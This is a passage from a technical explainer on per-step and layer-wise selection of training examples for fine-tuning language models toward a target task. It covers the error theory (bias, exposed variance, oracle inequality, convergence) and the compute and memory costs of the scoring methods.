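| Target-Only | (−3, 1.5) | 0 | 11.25 |

So the larger feasible set guarantees an update at least as near to the target gradient only if the search within it is exact, and the experiments used top-k, which doesn't always find the nearest update. Whether the overshoot is harmful depends on the step size, because distance is the right measure only for a step of $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the target loss. By the score derived from that bound, the top-k update in this example is better than the nearest one whenever the step is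 shorter than $0.75/\beta$. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate may well use steps in that range, though nobody knows $\beta$ for a real language model.

### Why one ranking does not suit every layer

The Layer-Wise Subset Update can help only if different layers need different examples. To check this, Hu and colleagues recorded every layer's scores while training Llama-3.2-1B on general data alone. They did this for all four of their question-answering pairs, such as Alpaca instructions with SAMSum dialogues as the target. At each step, they ranked the same eight general examples once for each layer and once for the whole model.

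An example's whole-model score is the sum of its layer scores, so layers with large scores influence the shared ranking most. Each transformer block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part that processes each token separately. The last matrix in this second part is the *down-projection*. In each of the four pairs, the down-projection of the first or second block had by far the largest scores of any layer. They were 22 to 38 times larger than those of the next-largest type of layer in the same block.

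The shared ranking largely followed the down-projection layer. Their Spearman rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) peaked between 0.88 and 0.94, depending on the pair. The query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, hardly agreed with the shared ranking. On the SAMSum pair, their correlations with it averaged 0.12 and 0.11, and no block exceeded 0.24. These two types make up 32 of the 112 matrices, and the Global Subset Update trains all 32 on examples chosen mainly to suit a different layer.

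A layer's parameter count does not explain the differences in score. The key matrix has the same shape as the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes along, but in the block with the dominant down-projection, the key matrix's scores were less than a tenth of the value matrix's.

The experiments used AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by its recent typical size. Query and key matrices therefore move by roughly as much as the others, even though their scores had little effect on which examples were chosen. Letting the layer with the largest scores dominate that choice would make sense if the parameters moved along the undivided update. Large scores come from large gradients, so that layer would then also account for most of the change in the target loss.

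A simpler remedy would be to keep a single subset but rescale the scores so that no layer can dominate. Hu and colleagues tried this by dividing each layer's scores by their average size before adding them. On the pairs where the general data matched the target poorly, this closed at most a small part of the gap to the Layer-Wise Subset Update. With LoRA on SAMSum, for instance, the summary score rose from 22.3 to 24.0, while separate subsets gave 29.2. Rescaling changes how much each layer influences the shared ranking, but if the layers' own rankings conflict, any single ranking will be a poor fit for some of them.

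Alternatively, training each layer on different examples might help regardless of which examples they are, perhaps by adding variety. To test this, the researchers drew a random subset of examples for each layer at every step. The results stayed within a couple of points of the Full-Training Update, below it as often as above.

The case study does not establish what the query and key layers gain from having their own subsets. A correlation near zero could mean that these layers need different examples, or that their scores are mostly noise and any examples would work equally well. The success of separate subsets shows that at least some layers benefit from their own rankings, but not which ones. Selecting separate examples for only the query and key layers would help settle this. The recorded scores also come from a model trained on the full general batches, and the layers' scores might be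 more or less correlated in a model trained with subset updates from the start.

### Weighted examples and parts of examples

Subset updates treat an example as either in or out. Hu and colleagues propose two finer versions, which they have not yet tested. The first replaces the subset with *soft weights*:

$$U_t^{\mathrm{soft}} = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i g_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 \Big\}$$

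Giving $k$ examples a weight of $1/k$ each and the rest zero produces an ordinary subset average, so this set contains the Global Subset Updates for every $k$. It is also easier to search, because small changes in the weights produce small changes in the update, and standard methods for quadratic problems can find the nearest point without comparing subsets.

In the two-parameter example, weights of 1/6 on example 3 and 5/6 on example 4 give (−1, 1.5), which matches the best layer-wise choice while using one set of weights for the whole model. But soft weights cannot reproduce every layer-wise update. For example, they cannot produce (−1, 2.5), because getting −1 in the first layer requires putting all the weight on examples 3 and 4, and then the second layer cannot exceed 2. Soft weights and separate layers relax the limit in different ways, and a developer could combine them by fitting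 separate weights for each layer.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 considerably restricts the possible updates. Without this requirement, a weight of 1.5 on each of examples 3 and 4 would give (−3, 1.5), exactly the target gradient. Filter-then-Weight leaves the sum of the weights free, while Chen and colleagues rescale theirs to add up to 1 so that the step keeps its usual size. The difference may be modest with AdamW, because dividing by the recent size of the updates largely cancels any constant factor in their length.

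The closest test of soft weights so far is the Filter-then-Weight comparison on TyDi QA, where fitted weights beat equal ones only when the method also accounted for AdamW's rescaling. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* supports soft weights less directly. Its method, ADAPT, keeps every training example and adjusts each one's learning rate during training according to measures of similarity. With the same amount of computation, ADAPT did better than both selecting data in advance and earlier methods that select during training. However, it does not look for the update nearest to a target gradient, so its results support weighting in general more than this version of it.

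The second proposal is to choose among tokens instead of whole examples. A long Alpaca answer might have one concise opening sentence followed by three paragraphs of elaboration. For a model learning to write short summaries, the opening could be useful and the rest harmful, but a subset update must include both or neither. Training already computes the gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of contributions from individual tokens, so a method could keep only some of them. With eight answers of 200 tokens each, it would choose among 1,600 tokens instead of eight examples.

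Attention carries what a layer computes at one token forward to later tokens, so the contribution at that token includes its effect on their predictions. Keeping only the contributions from the opening sentence would therefore still train the model partly on the three paragraphs that follow it.

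## Bias and noise in each kind of update

The target gradient used at each step is estimated from very few examples, often just one, so the feasible update nearest to the estimate may not be the one nearest to the true target gradient. In the two-parameter example with four general gradients, the estimate was (−3, 1.5). If the true target gradient were (−1, 1), the Target-Only Update, which copies the estimate, would miss it by a squared distance of 4.25. The Full-Training Update, (1, 1), would miss it by 4. The best global pair, (−1, 0.5), would miss it by 0.25, because no pair of general examples could reproduce the large error in the estimate.

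Hu and colleagues judge an update by this squared distance, averaged over all the general and target batches that the step might draw. This average is the *mean squared error*:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(u) = \mathbb{E}\,\|u - g_\star\|^2$$

### When a step is sure to help

The *descent lemma* connects this error to the target loss. If the step size $\eta_t$ is at most $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the target loss, then

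$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_\star(\theta_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{L}_\star(\theta_t) - \frac{\eta_t}{2}\left(\|g_\star\|^2 - \mathrm{MSE}(u_t)\right)$$

The lemma's guarantee that a step lowers the expected target loss holds only while the update's mean squared error is below $\|g_\star\|^2$, the squared length of the true target gradient. An update of zero has an error of exactly $\|g_\star\|^2$, so the guarantee requires an update that is closer to the true gradient, on average, than zero is.

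The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof starts from the same curvature bound that produced the "nearest update" rule, rewrites it in terms of the error, and then drops a term, $-\tfrac{\eta_t}{2}(1 - \beta\eta_t)\,\mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2$, that could only have improved the result. This term is zero at a step size of $1/\beta$ but can be large for smaller steps. For example, an update that is always three times the true gradient has an error of $4\|g_\star\|^2$ and fails the condition badly, although a short enough step along it would lower the loss. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023), a survey of training with inexact gradients, includes convergence results that cover such updates. These results require the inner product of the average update and the true gradient to be at least $\|g_\star\|^2$, and they use smaller steps when the updates are long.

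### The errors at the two ends

Hu and colleagues split the error of any update into two parts. The *bias* is the expected squared distance from the true target gradient to the nearest feasible update, which is the error that would remain if the developer knew the target gradient exactly. The *excess error* is the additional error from choosing the update using an estimate of that gradient.

At the two ends of the range, both parts have exact formulas. The Full-Training Update has only one candidate, so its excess error is zero and its whole error is bias:

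$$\mathrm{MSE}(u_t^{\mathrm{tr}}) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\mathrm{tr}})}{n} + \|g_\star - g_{\mathrm{tr}}\|^2$$

Here $g_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the expected general gradient. Its distance from the expected target gradient is the *mismatch* between the two kinds of data. $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single general examples, and its trace is the sum of the variances of the gradient's entries. Averaging over $n$ examples divides this noise variance by $n$.

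The Target-Only Update can go in any direction, so its bias is zero and its whole error is excess:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(u_t^\star) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\star)}{m}$$

where $\Sigma_\star$ is the covariance matrix for single target examples.

In this example, the squared mismatch is 4, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\mathrm{tr}}) = 16$, $n = 8$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\star) = 48$. The Full-Training Update has an error of $4 + 16/8 = 6$, regardless of the number of target examples. With $m$ target examples, the Target-Only Update has an error of $48/m$, so the errors are equal when $m = 8$. The table shows which updates are guaranteed to make progress early in training, when the squared target gradient is 9, and later, when it has fallen to 5.

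| Target examples per step ($m$) | Target-Only error | Full-Training error | Guaranteed progress at 9 | Guaranteed progress at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 6 | Full-Training | Neither |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | Both | Neither |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | Both | Neither |
| 10 | 4.8 | 6 | Both | Target-Only |
| 16 | 3 | 6 | Both | Target-Only |

The Full-Training Update's error stays at 6 while the target gradient shrinks, so the update loses its guarantee as training nears the goal. The Target-Only Update has the same problem, but a larger target batch can make its error arbitrarily small.

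### Mismatch outlasts noise

The lemma treats mismatch and noise alike, but smaller steps reduce the harm from noise and not the harm from mismatch. With one target example per step and a squared gradient of 9, the Target-Only Update's error of 48 is far above the lemma's limit. Its average is still the true gradient, though. Keeping the term that the lemma drops, the expected fall in the target loss is at least

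$$\eta_t\left(9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\eta_t\,(9 + 48)\right)$$

which is positive for any step size below about $0.32/\beta$. The noise appears only in the second part, which shrinks with the square of the step size. Over many small steps, the random errors largely cancel.

The same reasoning shows that the Full-Training Update can still make progress in some cases the lemma doesn't cover. At a squared target gradient of 5, its error of 6 is too large for the lemma. But the squared mismatch alone is 4, so the general gradient's inner product with the target gradient must be at least $5 - 2\sqrt{5} \approx 0.5$, and sufficiently small steps still help on average. Once the squared target gradient is below 4, this inner product may be negative, in which case smaller steps would only slow the harm.

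Hu and colleagues count the general batch's sampling noise, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\mathrm{tr}})/n$, as bias. A statistician judging the batch average as an estimate of the target gradient would call this term variance and only the squared mismatch bias. Hu and colleagues instead classify error by the batch it comes from. The general batch determines the feasible set, so its sampling noise moves the set closer to the target gradient or farther away. Unlimited target data would remove the excess error but not this error. A high "bias" in their sense can therefore come from a small general batch as well as from unsuitable general data. In the worked case, raising $n$ from 8 to 64 would lower the Full-Training Update's bias from 6 to 4.25 without any change in the data.

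### How noisy target gradients are

The Target-Only Update meets the lemma's condition when $m$ exceeds $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\star)/\|g_\star\|^2$. Researchers call this ratio the *gradient noise scale* and use it to choose batch sizes. In the worked case it is 48/9 (about 5.3) at first and 9.6 later.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gradient noise scale over more than 400 training runs. For well-tuned language models of up to a billion parameters, it ended between half a million and a million tokens. An example in the question-answering experiments of Hu and colleagues has at most 512 tokens, so half a million tokens would be about a thousand examples per step. *OpenGNS* measured pretraining on varied web text. Chat summaries are much more alike, so their gradients are probably less noisy. But even a noise scale a hundred times smaller would call for about ten examples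 per step, and the experiments used one.

A developer can estimate the ratio from the lengths of gradients at two batch sizes, because the average squared length for a batch of $m$ is $\|g_\star\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\star)/m$. In the worked case, this average would be 57 for single examples and 15 for batches of eight, and solving the two equations gives $\|g_\star\|^2 = 9$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\star) = 48$. But reliable estimates take a lot of data. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) compared batches of 1 and 64 for the OLMo models and averaged over 4,096 batches, or about 260,000 sequences. A developer with sixteen target examples has far too few for this. The result also depends on how the model is trained. In one comparison by Aach and colleagues, larger learning rates alone changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten.

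### Noise that can change the choice

Because a subset update uses the target gradient only to choose among candidates, some errors in the estimate have no effect.

If the true target gradient is (0, 1.5), the feasible update (2, 1) is better than (2, 3), because its squared distance from the gradient is 4.25 rather than 6.25. If the estimated gradient is too high by 5 in the first entry, the distances become 9.25 and 11.25, and the step still chooses (2, 1). Both updates have the same first entry, so an error there changes both distances equally. If the estimate is instead too high by 1 in the second entry, the distances become 6.25 and 4.25, and the step chooses (2, 3), which is farther from the true gradient.

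In general, the noise $\xi = \hat g_\star - g_\star$ affects the comparison between two candidates $u$ and $u'$ only through the inner product $\langle u - u', \xi\rangle$. Let $D_t$ be the space of all directions that combinations of such differences can produce. The *exposed variance* is the expected squared length of the noise within that space:

$$\mathcal{V}(U_t) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{Proj}_{D_t}\,\xi\|^2$$

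In the example, $D_t$ contains only changes to the second entry. If the noise had variance 1 in each entry, its total variance would be 2, but its exposed variance would be only 1.

Exposed variance measures noise that could change the choice, whether or not it does. If the noise in the second entry never exceeded 0.1, the first candidate would always win, so the excess error would be zero even though the exposed variance is positive.

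### The oracle inequality

Hu and colleagues use exposed variance to bound the error of any update that takes the feasible point nearest to the estimated target gradient:

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(u_t)} \le \sqrt{\mathcal{B}(U_t)} + 2\sqrt{\mathcal{V}(U_t)}$$

where $\mathcal{B}(U_t)$ is the bias. This is an *oracle inequality*, because it compares the actual choice with that of an imaginary oracle that knows the true gradient.

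The proof is short. Write $\zeta$ for the exposed part of the noise and $u^\dagger$ for the oracle's choice. The unexposed part never affects a comparison, so the actual choice $u_t$ is also the feasible update nearest to $g_\star + \zeta$. In particular, it is at least as near to that point as $u^\dagger$ is. The points $g_\star$ and $g_\star + \zeta$ are a distance $\|\zeta\|$ apart, so switching from one to the other changes any distance by at most $\|\zeta\|$. Making the switch once for $u_t$ and once for $u^\dagger$ gives

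$$\|u_t - g_\star\| \le \|u^\dagger - g_\star\| + 2\|\zeta\|$$

Taking the root mean square of both sides over all possible batches gives the inequality. The argument holds even if the candidates don't change smoothly from one to the next, so it also covers lists of subset averages.

For the Full-Training Update, the exposed variance is zero and the inequality gives the exact error. For the Target-Only Update, it gives $4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\star)/m$, which is four times too large. For updates between these two, the bound can be too loose to show which update has the lowest error. Suppose that, in the worked case, the Global Subset Update had a bias of 4.5 and an exposed variance of $1/m$. At $m = 1$, its actual error would be between 4.5 and 17. The Full-Training Update has an error of 6, so the Global Subset Update could be much better or much worse. The bound drops below 6 only at $m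 = 38$, by which point the Target-Only Update has an error of about 1.3. Choosing an update by the bound would therefore always rule out the Global Subset Update, even though it might well be the best choice with one target example.

### How many directions the noise can use

Exposed variance depends on how many independent directions separate the candidates. For the Global Subset Update, the difference between two subset averages is a linear combination of general gradients whose coefficients sum to zero. Every such combination is also a linear combination of the $n - 1$ differences between the first general gradient and the others. With $n = 8$, noise can therefore affect the choice along at most seven independent directions, even though there are 70 possible subsets of four.

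The Layer-Wise Subset Update has up to seven such directions in each layer, or at most 784 across the 112 weight matrices in the blocks of Llama-3.2-1B. With LoRA, each of the 224 small matrices counts as a layer, so the limit is 1,568. Noise can affect the Target-Only Update in all $d$ directions, about a billion when every parameter is trainable. In the table, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of a single target example's gradient in any direction.

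| Update | Bias | Exposed directions ($n = 8$) | Exposed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Training | Squared mismatch plus $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\mathrm{tr}})/8$ | 0 | 0 |
| Global Subset | No general formula | At most 7 | At most $7\sigma^2/m$ |
| Layer-Wise Subset, 112 layers | At most that of Global Subset | At most 784 | At most $784\sigma^2/m$ |
| Target-Only | 0 | $d$ | $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\star)/m$ |

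Even the Layer-Wise Subset Update leaves out more than 99.9999% of a billion directions, but it may remove a smaller share of the noise, because gradient noise is rarely spread evenly. The gradients of general and target examples come from the same model processing the same kind of language, so the directions separating the general examples may well be among those where target examples vary most.

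The classical way to measure how much noise can affect the choice is to count candidates rather than directions, since a shorter list offers fewer chances for a bad candidate to look good. Hu and colleagues combine the two measures. For choosing $k$ of $n$ examples, each layer contributes the smaller of its number of directions and $2\ln\binom{n}{k} + 2$. With four of eight examples, these are 7 and about 10.5, so counting directions gives the better bound. With four of 128, they would be 127 and about 34, so counting candidates would be better.

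The theory establishes only part of the ordering in the bias column. The layer-wise update's bias cannot be higher than the Global Subset Update's, because the layer-wise feasible set contains every Global Subset Update. But the average of all eight general examples generally doesn't equal the average of any four, so the Global Subset Update doesn't necessarily have a lower bias than the Full-Training Update. Halving the batch also increases noise. In the worked case, four general examples picked at random would have an error of 4 + 16/4 = 8, compared with 6 for the full batch. Choosing among the 70 possible subsets therefore improves on the full batch only if it lowers the error by more than 2 compared with a random choice.

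Chen and colleagues worked out when a subset can beat the whole batch in a simpler setting, where the target is the general data itself and there is no mismatch. They assume that every example carries the same signal but a different amount of noise, and they let the method weight the examples it keeps. For half the batch to beat the whole, some examples must be much noisier than others. The arithmetic mean of the signal-to-noise ratio over the best half must be more than twice its harmonic mean over the whole batch. On real fine-tuning batches, the first mean was between two and six times the second, so half a batch can often beat the whole.

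### From one step to a whole run

A fixed error eventually stops progress, because the target gradient shrinks during training. For the updates to keep helping, their errors must shrink along with it. Hu and colleagues call this requirement *coverage*. Write $R_t$ for the right-hand side of the oracle inequality at step $t$, which limits the size of the error. At every step, the feasible set must satisfy

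$$R_t \le q\,\|g_\star(\theta_t)\| + \phi_t$$

for some fixed $q$ below 1. Here $q$ is the fraction of the target gradient's length that the error may reach, and $\phi_t$ is an allowance for error that does not shrink with the gradient.

If the step size $\eta$ and the allowance $\phi$ stay constant, the average squared target gradient over $T$ steps satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t<T}\mathbb{E}\,\|g_\star(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{4\Delta_0}{(1-q^2)\,\eta T} + \frac{2(1+q^2)}{(1-q^2)^2}\,\phi^2$$

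where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the starting target loss and the lowest possible one. The first term fades as training continues. The second is a floor that more steps cannot lower. It rises steeply as $q$ approaches 1, from about $4.4\phi^2$ at $q = 0.5$ to about $100\phi^2$ at $q = 0.9$. A feasible set that only just covers the target gradient therefore gives a very weak guarantee.

With no allowance, the floor is zero and the target gradient goes to zero. The target loss may still be above its lowest value, because the gradient is also zero at a poor local minimum. Hu and colleagues also assume the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its lowest value. The gap to the lowest loss then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, and the parameters converge to a point where the target loss is lowest.

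When mismatch persists, training cannot reduce the target gradient below a certain floor. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved that training with a constant error in the gradient reaches only the neighbourhood of a solution, and gave an example where no stronger guarantee is possible. For example, the Full-Training Update with very small steps settles where the expected general gradient is zero, so the mismatch there equals the length of the target gradient. If the squared mismatch there is 4, the squared length of the target gradient is also 4, and further training on the general data will not reduce it.

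For subset updates, coverage shows what a finer division of the model costs. Suppose there is no allowance, the nearest feasible update misses a fraction $\rho$ of the squared target gradient, and the noise of one target example has a variance of at most $\sigma_1^2\|g_\star\|^2$ in any direction. With $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ exposed directions, the theory guarantees convergence if

$$m > \frac{4\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}\,\sigma_1^2}{(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2}$$

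If $\sigma_1^2 = 0.01$, a Global Subset Update with seven exposed directions and $\rho = 0.25$ would need two target examples per step. A Layer-Wise Subset Update with 784 directions might reduce $\rho$ to 0.04, but it would need 50 target examples per step. The finer update therefore follows the target better but needs a much larger target batch before the theory's guarantee applies.

The question-answering experiments use a single target example and 224 LoRA matrices, so $\sigma_1^2$ would have to be below about 1/6,300 to meet the threshold, even if the feasible set missed nothing. No one has measured whether it is. Meeting the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for training to go well, so training may succeed even when the threshold is far from met, though the theory would not then explain why.

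### Which update the theory favours

Hu and colleagues sketch how the best choice should depend on the size of the target batch and on the mismatch.

| Mismatch | Favoured update as the target batch grows |
|---|---|
| Small | Full-Training, then Global Subset, then Group-Wise Subset, then Target-Only |
| Moderate | Full-Training, then Group-Wise Subset, then Target-Only |
| Large | Group-Wise Subset even with fairly small target batches, then Target-Only |

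The Target-Only Update eventually has the lower error in every row, because it has no bias and its error falls as $1/m$. The greater the mismatch, the fewer target examples it needs to outperform the Full-Training Update. In the worked case, raising the squared mismatch from 4 to 22 would raise the Full-Training error to 24, and the two updates would tie at two target examples instead of eight. With no mismatch, they would tie at 24.

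Subset updates do best in the middle, where the target batch is too noisy to follow freely but informative enough to choose among a few candidates. Their errors depend less regularly on $m$. When some bias remains, the oracle inequality bounds the excess error by a quantity that falls only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. This is the worst case, where several candidates are almost equally good. If one candidate is clearly best, the probability of choosing wrongly falls exponentially with $m$.

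The sketch plots exact formulas for the two ends but upper bounds for the subset updates, with constants that Hu and colleagues made up for illustration. If the bound is too high by a factor of three for one method and ten for another, the sketch can easily reverse their true order. Developers therefore can't use it to find the batch size at which they should switch methods. The sketch is more useful for its qualitative prediction that finer subset updates should gain most where the general data match the target poorly.

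### How strong the assumptions are

Coverage is the most important assumption, and a developer cannot check it because both sides of the condition involve the unknown target gradient. It is especially demanding when the floor is zero, because the general data must then provide a useful direction all the way to the best solution, and the exposed noise must disappear there too. The noise could disappear if the model fitted every target example perfectly, since each example's gradient would then be zero. Hu and colleagues warn against assuming this just because a model is large.

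They also assume that the noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that extreme errors are about as rare as under a bell curve or rarer. Chen and colleagues point to research finding heavy-tailed gradient noise in language-model training, where extreme errors are more common. The bound based on the number of candidates requires extreme errors to be rare, but the oracle inequality requires only a finite variance, and the count of exposed directions requires only a limit on the variance in each direction.

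The guarantees all assume an exact projection followed by a plain gradient step, but the experiments used top-k selection and AdamW. A result by Chen and colleagues suggests that squared error is still a reasonable measure with an optimizer like AdamW. In their convergence bound, the method of choosing examples matters only through the squared error of its updates, with each entry's error weighted according to the optimizer's rescaling. However, their analysis leaves out AdamW's running average of past updates, and an update with a small unweighted error could have a large weighted error.

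The most serious gap is that the theory assumes every step draws new target examples, while the experiments draw repeatedly from the same sixteen or so. Hu and colleagues note that their results then hold for the average loss on those sixteen examples. A model can lower this loss by memorizing them, even if its summaries of other dialogues get worse. Extending the guarantees to unseen examples would require a bound on how far the gradient on the sixteen can drift from the true target gradient over the whole run, and the theory has none. The theory therefore explains how limits steady each step against noise, but it does not prove that they prevent overfitting.

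None of these results concerns retention either. Every error, bias and floor refers to the target loss, so an update could have no error by these measures and still erase an ability that the target does not use. Guaranteeing retention would require a separate loss for those abilities and a limit on how much each update can raise it.

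## Computing the updates in one training step

A subset update requires scoring every general example against the target gradient at every step, and the layer-wise version requires doing so in every layer. Ordinary training doesn't compute a separate gradient for each example, so this scoring takes extra computation, extra memory or both.

### Why training produces only the sum

Most of a language model's parameters sit in *linear layers*, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. For a token with input vector $a$, the output is $e = Wa$. The *forward pass* runs the batch through the layers in order and computes the loss. The *backward pass* then goes from the last layer to the first and computes each layer's *output gradient* $\delta$, the rate at which the loss rises with each entry of $e$. The weight matrix's gradient for example $i$ is

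$$G_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \delta_{i,\tau}\, a_{i,\tau}^\top$$

where $\tau$ runs over the example's $T$ tokens. Each term is an *outer product*, a table of every entry of $\delta$ multiplied by every entry of $a$.

Training software stacks the inputs and output gradients of all tokens in the batch into two matrices and multiplies them. This sums over tokens and examples in one fast operation, without computing the individual $G_i$. The result doesn't show what each example contributed. If a weight's gradient is 3 for one example and −3 for another, the sum is 0, the same as if both gradients were 0.

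Storing every $G_i$ takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters (*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, 2026). For a model with three billion parameters, eight gradients stored as 16-bit numbers would take about 48 GB, the entire memory of the A40 GPU on which Hu and colleagues ran their speed tests.

The added time per step depends heavily on the implementation. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, describe an optimizer that takes smaller steps for parameters on which the examples disagree, so it also needs per-example information. In pretraining, a direct implementation took 1.59 times as long per step as AdamW, and a more careful one took 1.046 times as long.

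### A second pass or a stored graph

The simplest solution is to run two forward and backward passes, the first to compute the scores and the second to train on the chosen examples. Memory use stays low because each pass frees its stored values as it goes. Hu and colleagues report that the published code for GREATS, Wang and colleagues' method for selecting data at every step, works this way.

Hu and colleagues timed a two-pass Global Subset Update with $n = 8$ general examples, $m = 1$ target example, $k = 4$ examples kept and $T = 512$ tokens per example. It took 33% to 60% longer than a standard step, depending on the model. The two passes together took less than twice as long as a standard step because the first computes no weight gradients and the second processes only the four kept examples.

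The other simple solution is to keep the whole *computation graph*, the record of operations and intermediate values that software such as PyTorch builds during the forward pass and normally discards during the backward pass. This avoids a second run, but the graph and the per-example quantities must then fit in memory together, which is impractical for large models.

### The one-pass method

A layer's input $a$ and output gradient $\delta$ are enough to score an example at that layer and compute its gradient there, so Hu and colleagues keep only these two and discard the rest of the graph. One training step goes as follows.

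1. Merge the general and target batches into one batch of $n + m$ examples and add up their losses. Examples in a batch do not affect one another's activations, so each gets the same output gradients as it would alone.
2. Run the forward pass, storing $a$ and $e$ for every layer as usual.
3. Run the backward pass. Once it has used a layer's $e$ to compute $\delta$, store $\delta$ in its place. The two have the same shape, so the swap takes no additional memory.
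4. Score the general examples from the stored pairs and select a subset.
5. Compute the average gradient of the selected examples, again from the stored pairs.
6. Release the pairs and pass the update to the optimizer.

The target examples are part of the merged loss but must stay out of the update. In the linear layers, step 5 excludes them by using only general examples. Normalization layers have no selection step, so Hu and colleagues wrote a custom backward pass that leaves the target examples out of those layers' gradients.

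*Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) had already used stored output gradients in private training. Private training limits each example's influence on the model, so it needs the length of each example's gradient before adding the gradients up. An earlier method ran the backward pass twice, once to compute the lengths and once to compute the sum of the limited gradients. Storing the output gradients from the first pass made the second unnecessary.

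Merging the batches works only if the target loss does not depend on the general examples. Otherwise, the target and general gradients mix, and the target gradient has to be computed in a separate pass. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Hu and colleagues computed the target gradient separately and reused it for several updates, which spread the extra computation across those updates.

### When each layer can release its memory

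In a model with three layers, the backward pass reaches layer 3 first. The Layer-Wise Subset Update can immediately score the examples for layer 3, select a subset, compute that layer's update and release its stored pairs before moving to layer 2. The Global Subset Update can't select a subset until all three layers have been scored, because an example's overall score is the sum of its scores in each layer. It must keep the pairs from layers 3 and 2 until then, and afterward return to each layer to compute the update. Selecting a subset for each group of a few consecutive layers requires storing more pairs at once than the Layer-Wise Subset Update, but fewer than the Global Subset Update.

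Memory use peaks just after the forward pass, when both methods hold the stored values of every layer, so releasing memory sooner does not by itself lower the peak. On Llama-3.2-3B, both methods peaked at 40.5 GB, compared with 37.9 GB for standard training. Most of the difference comes from the added target example.

The timing of selection matters when a developer uses *activation checkpointing*. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) describes this technique as storing only the input to each transformer block and recomputing everything else during the backward pass, which adds one extra forward pass per step. Layer-wise selection works with checkpointing because it finishes with each layer before the recomputed values are discarded, whereas global selection in one pass has to keep those values.

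| Peak memory with checkpointing (GB) | Standard training | Layer-Wise Subset | Global Subset, one pass | Global Subset, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 4.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 10.3 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The two-pass version avoids the extra memory, but with checkpointing it took 38% to 85% longer than standard training. The memory gap is small on the largest model, probably because its weights and optimizer averages use most of the memory.

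### Four ways to compute a score

Suppose a general example has one token with input (3, 1) and output gradient (1, 2), and the target example has one token with input (1, 1) and output gradient (2, 0).

*Direct* scoring computes both weight gradients and takes their inner product. The general gradient has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the target gradient has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), so the score is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 8$.

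*Ghost* scoring, which Wang and colleagues introduced for GREATS, gets the same number without computing either gradient. The inner product of two outer products equals the inner product of their output gradients times the inner product of their inputs, here $2 \times 4 = 8$. For longer examples, the method does this for every pair of a general token and a target token:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{\tau,\tau'} \langle \delta_{i,\tau}, \delta^\star_{j,\tau'}\rangle \,\langle a_{i,\tau}, a^\star_{j,\tau'}\rangle$$

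If each example has 512 tokens, there are about 262,000 token pairs for each combination of a general example and a target example. The total number of pairs quadruples if the examples are twice as long, and doubles if there are twice as many target examples.

*Per-token* scoring, which Hu and colleagues propose, computes only the average target gradient, as a matrix $\hat G_\star$, and applies it to each general token:

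$$s_i = \sum_{\tau} \delta_{i,\tau}^\top\, \hat G_\star\, a_{i,\tau}$$

In the example, multiplying the target gradient by the general input gives (8, 0), whose inner product with (1, 2) is again 8. All the target examples go into one matrix, so adding more of them adds little computation.

*Compressed* scoring first shrinks the inputs and output gradients with small projection matrices. For a layer 2,048 wide, projecting each to 64 entries reduces the gradient from 4.2 million numbers to 4,096. The scores are then approximate, which worsens the results in some layer-wise runs.

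The table gives the extra resources required for one layer with a square weight matrix of width $w$, where $\kappa$ is the length of a compressed gradient.

| Scoring method | Arithmetic operations | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $2(n+m)Tw^2 + nw^2$ | $(n+1)w^2$ |
| Ghost | $4nmT^2w$ | $2nmT^2$ |
| Per-token | $2(n+m)Tw^2 + nTw$ | $w^2 + nTw$ |
| Compressed | Proportional to $(n+m)T\kappa$ | $(n+1)\kappa$ |

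Ghost scoring takes fewer operations than direct scoring when the total number of target tokens, $mT$, is below about half the layer width, $w/2$. For a layer 2,048 wide, the threshold is about 1,000 tokens, such as two examples of 512 tokens each. Hu and colleagues' measurements on TinyLlama-1.1B follow the same pattern.

| Scoring time per step (ms) | 512 tokens, 1 target | 2,048 tokens, 1 target | 8,192 tokens, 1 target | 512 tokens, 4 targets | 512 tokens, 8 targets |
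|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 132 | 366 | 1,353 | 161 | 198 |
| Ghost | 39 | 519 | 10,855 | 138 | 267 |
| Per-token | 88 | 335 | 1,351 | 121 | 160 |
| Compressed | 25 | 57 | 218 | 25 | 25 |

At 512 tokens, per-token scoring took a third less time than direct scoring, although the two need almost the same amount of arithmetic. Direct scoring also has to write eight full gradients to memory and read them back.

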